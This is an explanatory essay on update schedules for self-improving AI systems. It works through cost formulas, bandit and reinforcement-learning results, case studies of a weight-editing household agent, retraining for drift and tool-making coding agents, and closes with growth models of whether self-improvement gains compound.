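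$$C(T)=\frac{K}{T}+\frac{gT}{2}$$

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The cost is lowest where its derivative, −*K*/*T*² + *g*/2, equals zero, which gives

$$T^*=\sqrt{\frac{2K}{g}}$$

Suppose an update takes 8 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models). Suppose also that the old version wastes computing time because it takes more steps to do the same work, and that this waste, measured in GPU-hours per hour, grows by 0.01 with each hour since the last update. The best interval between updates is then √(2 × 8/0.01) = 40 hours.

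| Hours between updates | Updating, per hour | Staleness, per hour | Total GPU-hours per hour |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8.00 | 0.005 | 8.005 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

Updating every hour costs 20 times as much as updating every 40 hours, and would occupy eight GPUs full-time. But updating at half or twice the best interval costs only 25% more than the minimum, so a rough estimate of *K* and *g* is usually good enough. For example, an estimate of *K* that is four times too high only doubles the interval.

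The engineer Ford W. Harris published the same formula in 1913 to calculate how many parts a factory should order at a time. Every order has a fixed cost, and larger orders leave more parts in storage. In a self-improving system, finished improvements waiting to be applied correspond to the stored parts.

By this formula, nearly continual updating is best when updates take almost no compute or when the environment changes fast. If *K* were 18 GPU-seconds (0.005 GPU-hours), the best interval would be one hour. If staleness instead grew a hundred times faster, the best interval would be four hours, although the system would lose 4 GPU-hours per hour even on that schedule.

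A single system may need separate update schedules for its scaffold and its weights, because changing the scaffold usually takes less compute. If a scaffold edit took 0.5 GPU-hours and a weight update took 200, and staleness grew equally fast in both, the best interval between updates would be 10 hours for the scaffold and 200 hours for the weights.

*K* should also include the risk of a bad update. A 1% chance of damage worth 400 GPU-hours adds 4 GPU-hours to *K*, which lengthens the best interval between updates from 40 to 49 hours.

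If building and testing an update takes ten hours, each new version is already ten hours out of date when it starts work. This delay adds 0.1 GPU-hours per hour no matter how often the system updates, but faster building can reduce it.

### When improvements arrive irregularly

The formula assumes that staleness grows steadily. Suppose instead that a large improvement becomes available about once every 100 hours, at unpredictable times, and saves 1 GPU-hour per hour. Staleness still grows by 0.01 per hour on average, so the best fixed interval is still 40 hours and the overhead is still 0.4 GPU-hours per hour. But many of those updates install nothing new, and when an improvement becomes available, it is installed 20 hours later on average.

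An event-triggered rule updates as soon as an improvement arrives. It uses 8 GPU-hours about once every 100 hours, or 0.08 GPU-hours per hour, which is a fifth of the figure for the clock-based rule.

This comparison assumes that the system can learn about an improvement without using any compute. Some signals take almost none, such as a drop in the success rate of ordinary work or the release of a new language model. But finding out whether an edit helps usually takes tests, which are a large part of *K*. Suppose a preliminary check takes 0.5 GPU-hours. Using 0.5 in place of *K*, the same formula gives a check every 10 hours. Per hour, the checks use 0.05 GPU-hours, waiting for the next check loses the equivalent of another 0.05, and the updates use 0.08. The total of 0.18 is less than half the total for the clock. In this example, the best policy is to check on a schedule and update only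 when there is something to install.

A trigger that relies on noisy measurements can also fire by mistake, so it needs a threshold, such as the margin in the acceptance rule from *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. That paper counts the data a system needs but not the computing time, so it doesn't show how often to check.

### When nobody knows how long an update will be useful

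A new model or a cancelled project can make an update worthless before its benefits have made up for the work of updating, so the system has to decide when to update without knowing how long the gain will last. Computer scientists study this as the rent-or-buy problem. For example, a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $10, but doesn't know how many days they will ski. A simple rule is to rent until the total rent equals the price of the skis, and then buy.

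For a self-improving system, running the old version is like renting, and updating is like buying. Suppose one available improvement would save 0.4 GPU-hours per hour and takes 8 GPU-hours to install. One rule is to wait until the old version has wasted 8 GPU-hours, which takes 20 hours, and then update. If the work ends before then, waiting was the right choice, because the system lost less than the update would have used. If the work continues, waiting and installing use 16 GPU-hours in total, while a system that knew the future would have updated immediately and used 8. The GPU-hours lost to waiting or used for installation are therefore never more than twice the minimum possible.

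No other fixed waiting time has a better guarantee. If the system updates after losing only 4 GPU-hours and the work then ends, it has used 12 when 4 would have been enough. If it waits until it has lost 16, it uses 24 when 8 would have been enough. Both totals are three times the minimum. Choosing the waiting time at random, with the right probabilities, guarantees an average of at most about 1.58 times the minimum.

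The guarantee also holds for a long series of updates, however irregularly the improvements arrive. The system updates whenever its losses since the last update reach *K*, so it loses 2*K* in every cycle, half from waiting and half from the update itself. A system that knew the future would lose at least *K* in the same period, because it would either update or suffer the same losses from waiting.

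When staleness grows steadily, the rule gives the same answer as the interval formula. In the first example, the losses reach 8 GPU-hours after exactly 40 hours. In the example with large, irregular improvements, the rule takes about 16 GPU-hours per improvement, compared with 8 for updating immediately and 40 for the clock. The rule needs no forecast of *g*, but it requires knowing how much the old version is losing.

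### When the system has to find out which version is better

Often a system can estimate that loss only by using both versions. Mathematicians study this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown results. The learner's regret is how much worse it does over *n* rounds than if it had always used the option that turned out best overall. If switching is free, a good learner can keep its regret to about √*n*, or 1,000 over a million rounds, even when an opponent has fixed all the results in advance to make learning hard. (These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors.)

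Adding a penalty for each switch makes the problem much harder. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that regret can then grow as *n*^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds. Their proof uses a case where the results of all the options drift up and down together, with one option always slightly better.

The coding assistant's owner could have this problem when alternating between an old and a new version. If the success rate falls during a week with the new version, the users' tasks may have been harder that week. Only the results just before and just after a switch are likely to come from similar tasks. The owner therefore learns little about the difference between the versions from a long run with one of them, and has to keep switching to learn more.

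A rough calculation gives the exponent. Let the better option be ahead by ε per round, and let each switch cost *c*. Each switch provides one noisy comparison, so detecting the difference takes about 1/ε² switches, at a cost of *c*/ε². A learner that doesn't detect it loses about ε*n*. The worst difference for the learner is one where these costs are equal:

$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}=\varepsilon n\quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon=\left(\frac{c}{n}\right)^{1/3},\qquad \text{cost}\approx c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$$

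With *c* = 1 and a million rounds, the worst difference is 0.01 and the learner makes about 10,000 switches. If each switch costs eight times as much, the learner should switch a quarter as often, so the total cost only doubles.

A simple schedule comes close to this limit. The learner keeps each choice for a block of about *n*^(1/3) rounds, which is 100 rounds out of a million, before reconsidering. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) proves that such blocks are not quite optimal. Gan's method switches at random times within each block and gives more weight to the results closest to a switch, since those contain the most information about the difference between the choices. This improves on a fixed schedule by only a logarithmic factor, so the fixed schedule loses fairly little.

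Dekel and colleagues also point out that the difficulty disappears if the learner sees the results of every option in every round. In that case, earlier methods keep regret at about √*n*, even with switching costs. A self-improving system can see both results by running the old and new versions on the same tasks. This takes extra computing, but the system can then compare the versions without switching between them.

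### How few updates are enough

If each option's average result stays fixed, a learner needs to update its choices only a few times. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, studied clinical trials, where doctors treat patients in groups and see the results of one group before planning the next. Their method uses two treatments equally often until a statistical test shows that one is better, and then gives only that one. If no test has shown a difference before the last batch, the method gives that batch the treatment with the higher average so far.

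For *M* batches of the right sizes, the worst-case regret grows as

$$n^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

again leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. For a million patients, this gives:

| Number of batches | Approximate regret |
|---|---:|
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| A decision after every patient | 1,000 |

For *n* patients, the number of batches needed to match updating after every patient grows only as log log *n*, which is about four for a million patients. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends this result from two options to any fixed number of options.

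However, each batch has to be larger than the last. With three batches, the method makes its first decision after roughly 2,700 patients and its second after about 139,000. With an early decision, a large difference can be found before it harms many people. A small difference takes longer to detect but does less harm to each patient. With five equal batches, the first decision would come after 200,000 patients. By then, 100,000 would have received the worse treatment, even if the difference had been obvious after the first hundred patients.

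Perchet and colleagues also tested their five-batch method in simulations. With normally distributed results and 10,000 to 40,000 patients, it had lower regret than UCB2, an established method that used about 50 batches. UCB2 did better in most of the other settings, but its extra batches can make a study much longer. If each batch of results takes six months, they calculate that a study would take a year and a half with their method and as long as 28 years with UCB2.

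For a self-improving system, this suggests checking soon after a change and then less and less often, as long as the tasks stay similar. If the tasks change over time, the system is closer to the case Dekel and colleagues studied, unless it compares its versions on the same tasks.

### Updating when the evidence has doubled

In a bandit problem, a choice affects only the current round. In reinforcement learning more generally, an action also changes the situation the learner faces next, so the learner needs a policy that covers every situation. Computing a new policy after every step would take a lot of computing time. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) describes an algorithm, UCRL2, that avoids this. UCRL2 counts how often it has taken each action in each situation, and computes a new policy only when one of these counts has doubled since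 the last policy change.

With a single count, the updates come after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 524,288 steps, which makes 20 updates in the first million steps. With *S* situations and *A* actions, the number of policies over *n* steps is at most

$$SA\log_2\left(\frac{8n}{SA}\right)$$

For one situation and one action, this bound is about 23. For ten situations with five actions each, it is about 864, which is still less than one policy per thousand steps.

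Waiting for the count to double works because each new observation improves the estimate less than the one before. The typical error of an average is proportional to one over the square root of the number of observations. After 1,000 observations, one more reduces the error by 0.05%, while another 1,000 reduce it by 29%. The proof by Jaksch and colleagues also shows that the algorithm loses little by using old estimates. In the main part of their bound, the errors add up to at most 2.41 times the square root of a count, compared with about 2 times if the algorithm updated after every step. Waiting therefore makes this part of the bound only about a fifth larger.

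Doubling is a poor rule if the world changes. After half a million steps, the system could wait another half a million before acting on new evidence, and the old evidence would still dominate its averages. Jaksch and colleagues have the algorithm discard everything and start again at times set by the expected number of changes. For nine changes in a million steps, it restarts about 460 times, with the last restarts about 6,500 steps apart. It restarts this often because the timing of the changes is unknown. With these restarts, the guaranteed bound on its regret grows as *n*^(2/3) instead of √*n*.

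### The cost of deciding

Deciding whether to update also takes computing that the system could have used for its work. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of when further thought is worthwhile. They treat a computation as an action with costs and benefits of its own. Its value is

$$\text{value}=\text{expected result after computing}-\text{expected result of acting now}-\text{cost of computing}$$

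A computation can have a positive value only if it might change what the system does.

Suppose an untested update has an even chance of saving a net 30 GPU-hours over its lifetime or wasting a net 10, not counting any testing. Installing it without a test would save (30 − 10)/2 = 10 GPU-hours on average. A perfect test would let the system install the update only if it is good, which would raise the average saving to 15. The test is worth running only if it uses less than 5 GPU-hours. If the update had a 95% chance of being good, the test would be worth at most half a GPU-hour, because it would rarely change the decision.

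Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so a system could go on forever deciding how long to deliberate. Russell and Wefald avoided this with approximations, such as assuming that the system will act immediately after the next computation. A fixed rule avoids most of the deliberation. In the example with the 40-hour interval, a schedule that is wrong by a factor of two wastes 0.1 GPU-hours per hour, so a better estimate of *g* can save at most that much.

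### The case for continual updating

The strongest argument for updating at once is that an improvement may help the system find the next one. If the version in use also produces the improvements, delaying one update delays every later improvement. The interval formula leaves this effect out because it treats each hour of staleness as a separate loss.

Updating more often has the same effect as compounding interest more often. Suppose a system finds improvements each hour that would add 1% to its current ability, but they help it find more only after it installs them. If it updates every hour, its ability after 400 hours is 1.01⁴⁰⁰, or about 53 times what it was at the start. If it updates every 40 hours, each update adds 40%, and its final ability is 1.4¹⁰, or about 29 times the original. The longer interval therefore loses almost half the final ability.

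At 8 GPU-hours each, the hourly updates would use 3,200 GPU-hours and the others 80, so the advantage depends on the system having enough compute. It also depends on gains building on each other this regularly, which Zhang and colleagues did not establish in their experiments with hyperagents.

Frequent updates have other advantages that don't depend on compounding. If performance falls after a single change, that change is probably the cause, but after an update with 20 changes, any of them could be. Frequent updates also keep the system's training data current, because its records come from a version much like the one it is about to train. Records from an older version may show mistakes that the current one no longer makes.

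Continual updating makes the most sense when an update, including its test, costs almost nothing and is easy to undo. Feedback also has to be fast and reliable enough to expose a bad change before the next few updates build on it. A note about a user's preferred programming language can meet these conditions, since the user will usually correct it if it is wrong. A change to the weights usually doesn't, because testing for lost skills takes many tasks. Idle GPUs can strengthen the case for continual updating, since running an update on them costs little more than electricity.

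A system can also learn continually but change its behaviour only occasionally. UCRL2 updates its counts at every step, which takes almost no computing, but computes a new policy, which takes much more, only when the counts have changed enough to matter. A coding assistant could likewise record every failure as it happens and wait to edit itself until it has enough failures to show a pattern.

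## What update schedules do AI systems follow?

AI systems update on schedules that range from every few steps of a task to every few months. The schedule depends partly on the resources an update takes, but also on how soon the system gets feedback on whether it was right and whether anything else relies on the system staying the same.

### A household agent that edits itself at night

The household agent that Fan and colleagues described in November 2026 alternates between stretches of work, called "days", and pauses, called "nights", when it edits its own weights. The agent runs on Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, in a text simulation of household tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. It has 50 steps per task and gives one command per step. If its reply reaches 512 tokens before it gives a command, it loses the step.

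The agent kept an edit on one night out of four. That night started with 128 practice tasks, in which 1,366 of 4,418 steps ended without a command. The agent searched the logs and found that every one of those replies had hit the token limit. It then compared its hidden states (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) in concise and overlong replies, and took the difference as a direction, *u*. Edits to the last layer and to layer 48 had no measurable effect. An edit to layer 16 seemed to make the replies longer, so the agent reversed its sign and tried several strengths. The edit it kept changes one matrix:

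$$W\leftarrow W+10\,uu^{\top}W$$

Since *u* has length one, this multiplies the part of the layer's output along *u* by eleven and leaves the rest alone.

The agent ran 13 paired tests that night, each comparing an edited version with the current one on the same practice tasks. Five showed a clear drop in wasted steps, and none showed a clear rise. In a final check on 256 reserved tasks, the share of wasted steps fell by 6.3 percentage points. The night's work took 7.7 hours on one GPU, not counting the opening tasks. Running the model for tests and measurements took 5.0 hours and the final check took 2.3, so the agent's own reasoning and programming took less than half an hour.

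On held-out tasks, which the agent attempted 48 times each, the edit raised the completion rate from 41.6% to 45.2% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 1.9 to 5.2 percentage points). The agent also used 15% fewer tokens per completed task. If computing time is proportional to tokens, the edit saves as much computing time as the night used after about 51 hours of work. If all four nights took as long, saving their combined time takes about 205 hours. A higher token limit might also have prevented many of the wasted steps, but the agent would then have used more tokens on longer replies at every step.

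A single kept edit can't show that one improvement builds on another. That would require at least a second kept edit and some sign that the first had made it easier to find. The agent started the third and fourth nights from the improved weights, but withdrew its edits both times. People also helped between nights. On the first night, which failed, half of the agent's comparisons used 16 tasks or fewer. The researchers then required short comparisons to cover at least 64 tasks.

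Three smaller models from the same family kept no edits. The 4-billion-weight model ran 15 tests, and stopped after its edit clearly made things worse in 14 of them. The 9-billion-weight model ran no tests before the final check, which its edit failed. The 2-billion-weight model completed too few tasks in a night to allow any measurement. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability appears as models get larger, but the two middle models ran for only one night each, and the largest model failed on three nights out of four.

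The experiment also provides little guidance on how long a day should be. Each night's update used practice tasks that the agent ran at the start of that night, so the amount of work since the previous night did not affect the evidence available for the update.

### Using the time between questions

A system can also use a pause to prepare for the next question. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) give a language model background text, such as a codebase, before the user asks about it. The model's weights stay the same, but it rewrites the text to include inferences that are likely to be useful and later answers questions from the new version.

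On maths problems adapted for the test, models that prepared the text in advance reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the computing at answer time. Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the text. On one set of problems, models did slightly better without preparation when they could use many tokens per answer, perhaps because the prepared text contained more distractions.

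Whether preparation in idle time saves money depends on how much more a token costs while a user is waiting. Lin and colleagues assume it costs ten times as much. On that assumption, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5 when each text had ten questions.

Suppose an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens at 10 units each, or 10,000 units. Preparing the text while the system is idle takes 20,000 tokens at 1 unit each and shortens every answer to 200 tokens, or 2,000 units. Including preparation, ten questions then cost 40,000 units instead of 100,000, but a single question costs 22,000 instead of 10,000. If idle tokens also cost 10 units each, preparation would more than double the total cost even with ten questions.

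A system can also use this idle time to tidy an agent's long-term memory, which is often called memory consolidation. Letta, a company where several of these researchers work, offers background agents that rewrite the main agent's memory. For the coding assistant, a background agent could replace thirty notes about forgotten tests with a single rule. But that rule may leave out an exception, such as a project whose tests charge a real credit card, so it is safer to keep the original notes too.

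### A copy that has to stay still

In some systems, updating immediately is a bad idea even though it would take almost no computation. The best-known example is the target network in deep Q-learning, a method that Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind used to teach a program to play Atari games.

The program's network estimates the points it can still expect after each possible move. It learns by comparing its estimate with a target:

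$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

Here *r* is the reward for the move, *s*′ is the next screen, *Q* is the estimated value of making move *a*′ there, and γ is the discount factor. The target therefore depends on an estimate that also comes from a network.

Suppose the network rates a move at 10 points and the target, which depends on the network's rating of the next screen, is 12. Training raises the first rating toward 12. But the next screen looks almost the same, so its rating rises too and the target moves to 13. If this continues, the ratings may swing back and forth or grow without limit.

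In the 2015 version, the targets come from an older copy of the weights, θ⁻, which the program replaces once every 10,000 training updates. Between replacements, the network has a fixed target to learn from. In the researchers' comparison, the average score on the game Breakout was 317 with the separate copy and 241 without it.

The interval formula would get this case wrong. Copying the weights takes almost no compute, so the formula gives an interval near zero. It counts staleness only as a loss, while here the old copy is useful because it is old. The updates don't have to be spaced out, though. A related method, also from 2015, moves the copy a thousandth of the way towards the current weights at every step, which is slow enough to keep the targets nearly still.

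### Retraining by the clock or by an alarm

Many companies use smaller models to detect fraud, forecast sales or predict which disks will fail. These models get worse as the world changes, a problem known as concept drift. A company can retrain them on a fixed schedule or only when monitoring software detects drift.

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared these policies in simulations. A simple linear classifier labelled a stream of 10,000 examples, and the correct labelling rule changed halfway through. Every policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. One alarm went off when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and another when a statistical test detected a change in the errors. The table gives the average accuracy after the change:

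| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Rule switches back and forth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Statistical test | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule performed best in the first two cases, even though it retrains at set times regardless of how the system is performing. The error threshold often triggered retraining in response to chance fluctuations, which used up the available retrains before the real change came. By contrast, a slow rise in errors rarely triggered the statistical test. In the third case the threshold performed best, but the difference could be due to chance.

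When retraining and installing a model took 520 steps, a schedule of one retrain every 500 steps skipped every other one because the previous retrain was still under way. After a sudden change, the same delay raised the threshold policy's accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7% because it stopped the policy from wasting its whole budget early.

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) reports the opposite ranking. In its synthetic test, a system that retrained in response to errors did better than one that retrained the same number of times on a regular schedule. The most likely explanation is that alarms work well when real changes stand out from the noise, and the changes in Dasari's study often didn't.

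In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict disk and computing job failures. Retraining only when a detector found a change in the data used up to 40% less energy than retraining on a schedule, provided the detector was reliable. Training on only recent data used up to 25% less energy than training on the full history.

Retraining may not be worthwhile even when an alarm correctly detects that the data has changed. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives the example of a model that estimates house prices. If prices have changed for studio apartments but users mostly ask about mansions, retraining the model will hardly help them.

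*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the schedule with the lowest combined cost of retraining and mistakes. Suppose a company can retrain once a month for ten months, and each month of newer data lowers the error rate by at most one point. A model retrained in month five then beats the original by at most five points in each of the remaining six months, or 30 points in all. No other month gives a larger gain, so retraining can't pay off if it costs more than getting 30% of one month's predictions wrong. Drift detectors ignore the cost of retraining, and the paper found that they recommend it far too often when it is expensive.

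Sometimes it is best to retrain a model rarely. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) studied models that each learn from many related time series, such as the sales of many products, and concluded that companies can safely retrain them less often, and in some cases not at all.

### Language models as fixed versions

Companies usually release a language model as a fixed version and don't change its weights until the next release, often months later. The version's name may include a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`.

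Companies wait between model updates partly because training and testing a large model is expensive. Keeping a version fixed also lets one round of safety tests cover every user and lets researchers repeat each other's experiments. It helps customers too, because the owner of a coding assistant, for example, can try the new version on old tasks and switch when the results look good. Customers therefore update at different times, even though the company releases the model to all of them at once.

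The drawback is that the model has no information about events after its training data ends, and it repeats the same mistakes with every user. Companies partly compensate by changing the scaffold, for example by adding a search tool or a line to the prompt.

### Changing in the middle of a task

Some agents update themselves during a task. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a scaffold of about 100 lines that can only run shell commands. After every step, the model gets a reminder to consider whether it would help to write a new tool, which is a small program for its own use. One such tool replaces text in a file and warns if it can't find the text, whereas the standard command does nothing and reports success. Another displays library records stored in a specialised format that came up in one project.

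On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, this helped all four models:

| Model | Basic scaffold | With tool-making | Change in cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | +1 cent |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | −1 cent |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | +12 cents |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | +2 cents |

For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, each additional solved task cost about $2.50. At 12 cents per task, tool-making would match the $22,000 cost of the Darwin Gödel Machine run after about 183,000 tasks.

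Reminding the agent about tools may matter more than permitting it to make them. On a sample of 50 tasks, the agent solved 62% without tools, 64% when only the first prompt mentioned them, and 76% with a reminder after every step. The last two results differ by only six tasks, so chance may have contributed. Making tools can also lead a weak model to do much worse. On the same sample, GPT-5-nano fell from 44% to 14% because it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

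The agent discards its tools when the task ends. This limits the damage from a bad tool, but it also keeps the agent from improving from one task to the next. Xia and colleagues suggest saving the useful tools for future tasks. The agent would then have to decide which ones to keep, which would require much of the testing it now avoids.

Test-time training does something similar with weights. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2024) trained a small adapter for each ARC puzzle on variations of that puzzle's own examples, used it to answer, and threw it away. SEAL's puzzle experiment builds on this approach. In late 2025, Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues applied test-time training to long documents, using a model that adjusts some of its weights as it reads instead of keeping every token in its cache. At 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times faster than a standard model, but it was much worse at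 retrieving an exact detail from the text. In both methods the next task starts from the original weights, so forgetting can't accumulate.

### Keeping what each example teaches

Continual learning means keeping such changes, and it works best when feedback is immediate. In Dasari's simulations, letting the classifier adjust its weights slightly after every example made the largest difference. Its accuracy after the change was then about 77%, whether or not it ever retrained. The best policy without these small updates, the fixed schedule, averaged 66%. On real loan data, the advantage of the small updates was only about one percentage point.

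These results come from a linear classifier that received the right answer straight after each prediction. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues point out that their failure-prediction models may not get the right answer that soon, because engineers may have to investigate the failure first. Until the answer is known, a model can't learn from that example, even if the update takes little compute.

Models that suggest code can follow very short update schedules because users accept or ignore each suggestion within seconds. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it trains its suggestion model on these reactions. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor needs a short interval because its training method relies on reactions to the current version. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance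 rate was 28% higher.

### The schedules side by side

| System | What changes | Trigger | Typical interval | Cost of an update | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household agent | One weight matrix | Pause between stretches of work | Any length | 7.7 GPU-hours | Paired tests, then 256 reserved tasks |
| Sleep-time compute | Stored text | Idle time before a question | Once per text | Extra idle-time tokens | None |
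| Target network | Older copy of the weights | Count of training updates | 10,000 updates | Almost nothing | None |
| Failure-prediction model | The whole model | Clock or drift alarm | A day to a month | One training run | Varies by company |
| Released language model | Usually all weights | Company's decision | Months | A large training run | Company's tests, then customers' own |
| Live-SWE-agent | Tools in the scaffold | Reminder after each step | About three tools per task | −1 to +12 cents per task | None |
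| Test-time training | An adapter or some of the weights | A new task or text | Every task | A short training run | None |

The systems that skip the check mostly make changes that are temporary or easy to discard.

The table can't show which schedule is best, because the systems do different work with different budgets. Dasari's study comes closest to a fair comparison, since every policy had the same limit on retrains. But the policies that retrained after an alarm often didn't reach that limit, and the small updates after each example didn't count towards it.

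There may be no equal-budget comparison of update schedules for language-model agents yet. Fan and colleagues compare one schedule with no updates. Xia and colleagues compare their agent with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines. Their agent solved 65.0% of the same 60 tasks, about eight percentage points more than the better of the two, but they took the other systems' scores from earlier work, and the budgets were very different. A fair test would give copies of one agent the same tasks and the same number of GPU-hours, and vary only when each copy updates.

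## Do the gains compound, or do the costs outrun them?

Gains compound if each round of self-improvement increases a system's research ability more than it increases the difficulty of finding the next improvement. Otherwise, each round still helps, but progress slows. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires compounding gains. Nobody has shown whether gains in AI compound, although one company's models now seem to be improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI.

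### The simplest growth model

Suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed set of chips. Software quality is the amount of useful work those chips can do with the current software. When quality doubles, the AI systems do research twice as fast.

Let *r* be the number of times quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. To double quality once more, the systems have to multiply that total by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last. But they now work twice as fast, which gives

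$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}}=\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}$$

If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these times:

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long as the last | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 2.2 years |
| 1.0 | as long as the last | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
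| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 8.1 months | 19.7 months | 27 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. At *r* = 1.5, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 29 months. Real software can't keep doubling forever, because every task takes some minimum amount of work. So *r* has to fall eventually, though the model doesn't show when.

Values of *r* slightly above and slightly below the dividing line at 1 would be hard to tell apart for several years. Progress speeds up at *r* = 1.1, where ten doublings take 3.8 years, and slows down at *r* = 0.9, where they take 7.2.

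### Estimating r

Researchers usually estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research grew. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given benchmark score halves every 8 months, while total research doubles every 10 months. Then *r* is 10/8, or 1.25.

Researchers at the research organisation Epoch AI made estimates of this kind in 2024 for fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Some were above 1 and others below. In 2025, Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, also a research organisation, put *r* for AI software slightly above 1, but their range was wide enough to include both a rapid acceleration and a marked slowdown.

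These estimates depend heavily on what counts as research. If the example above counts only researchers, it leaves out the growing number of chips they used for experiments. With the chips included, total research might have doubled every 6 months, and *r* would then be 0.75, which predicts a slowdown instead.

The past also differs from the model. Human researchers made most of the earlier progress, with more chips every year, while in the model, AI systems do the work with a fixed number of chips. An average over past years may also be too high for the future if the easiest improvements came first.

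### Experiments need the same chips

O’Shei (2026) objects in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that although AI can cut the time for writing and debugging an experiment from days to hours, validating the idea still takes cluster time, power and clean data. Producing experiments faster therefore makes the queue for chips longer.

How much this matters depends on how far good thinking can replace experiments. A common assumption in economics is that research output is proportional to

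$$\sqrt{L\times E}$$

where *L* is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and *E* is the computing available for experiments. With ten times the labour and the same computing, research goes 3.2 times as fast. At one extreme, where every idea needs its own experiment of a fixed size, ten times the labour adds nothing once the chips are busy. At the other, researchers could replace most experiments with better reasoning and get nearly the full tenfold gain.

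The square root makes compounding much harder. If software quality doubles and only labour benefits, research goes 1.41 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last, so *r* has to exceed 2 for progress to speed up. At *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes 12% longer than the one before.

But better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the computing, a company can run twice as many experiments of the old size. If this held for every improvement, labour and experiments would double together, and the threshold would return to 1. It probably holds for tests on small models. But some flaws appear only at full size, and testing for them takes more computing as the models grow.

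AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a company that runs more of them has fewer chips left for experiments. Adding human researchers doesn't use up chips in this way.

### The work that stays with people

People also limit the speed of research for as long as they do part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI does 90 hours of that work ten times faster. The project now takes 19 hours, which is 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 10 hours of human work would limit the gain to a factor of ten.

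This is why figures for one kind of work can mislead. Anthropic reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If an engineer used to spend 40% of the day writing code and now does that part eight times faster, the same day's work takes 65% as long, so the engineer is only about 1.5 times as fast overall. An engineer can gain more by taking on projects that used to need too much code to be worthwhile. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

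The share of work that needs a person is shrinking. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a test of making training code run faster, the speed-up rose from about 3 times with a model from May 2025 to about 52 times with one from April 2026. These are the company's own unaudited figures. The test result doesn't mean Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster, because its real training code presumably has many of these improvements already.

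Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter measure, serial labour acceleration. A fourfold acceleration means that AI is as useful to the company as letting its technical staff work four hours in every hour without AI. Those extra hours would speed up meetings and thinking as well as coding, so a large value is hard to reach. Redwood Research doubts that Anthropic had reached four.

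### Training takes time

The growth model also assumes that an improvement helps with research as soon as somebody finds it. This is roughly right for scaffold changes and for code that makes a model run faster, but a better training method doesn't help until a new model has finished training, which may take months.

Suppose every generation takes six months, and each does its research with the model from the generation before. If the first generation doubles software quality, later ones multiply it by these amounts:

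| Generation | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1.0 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
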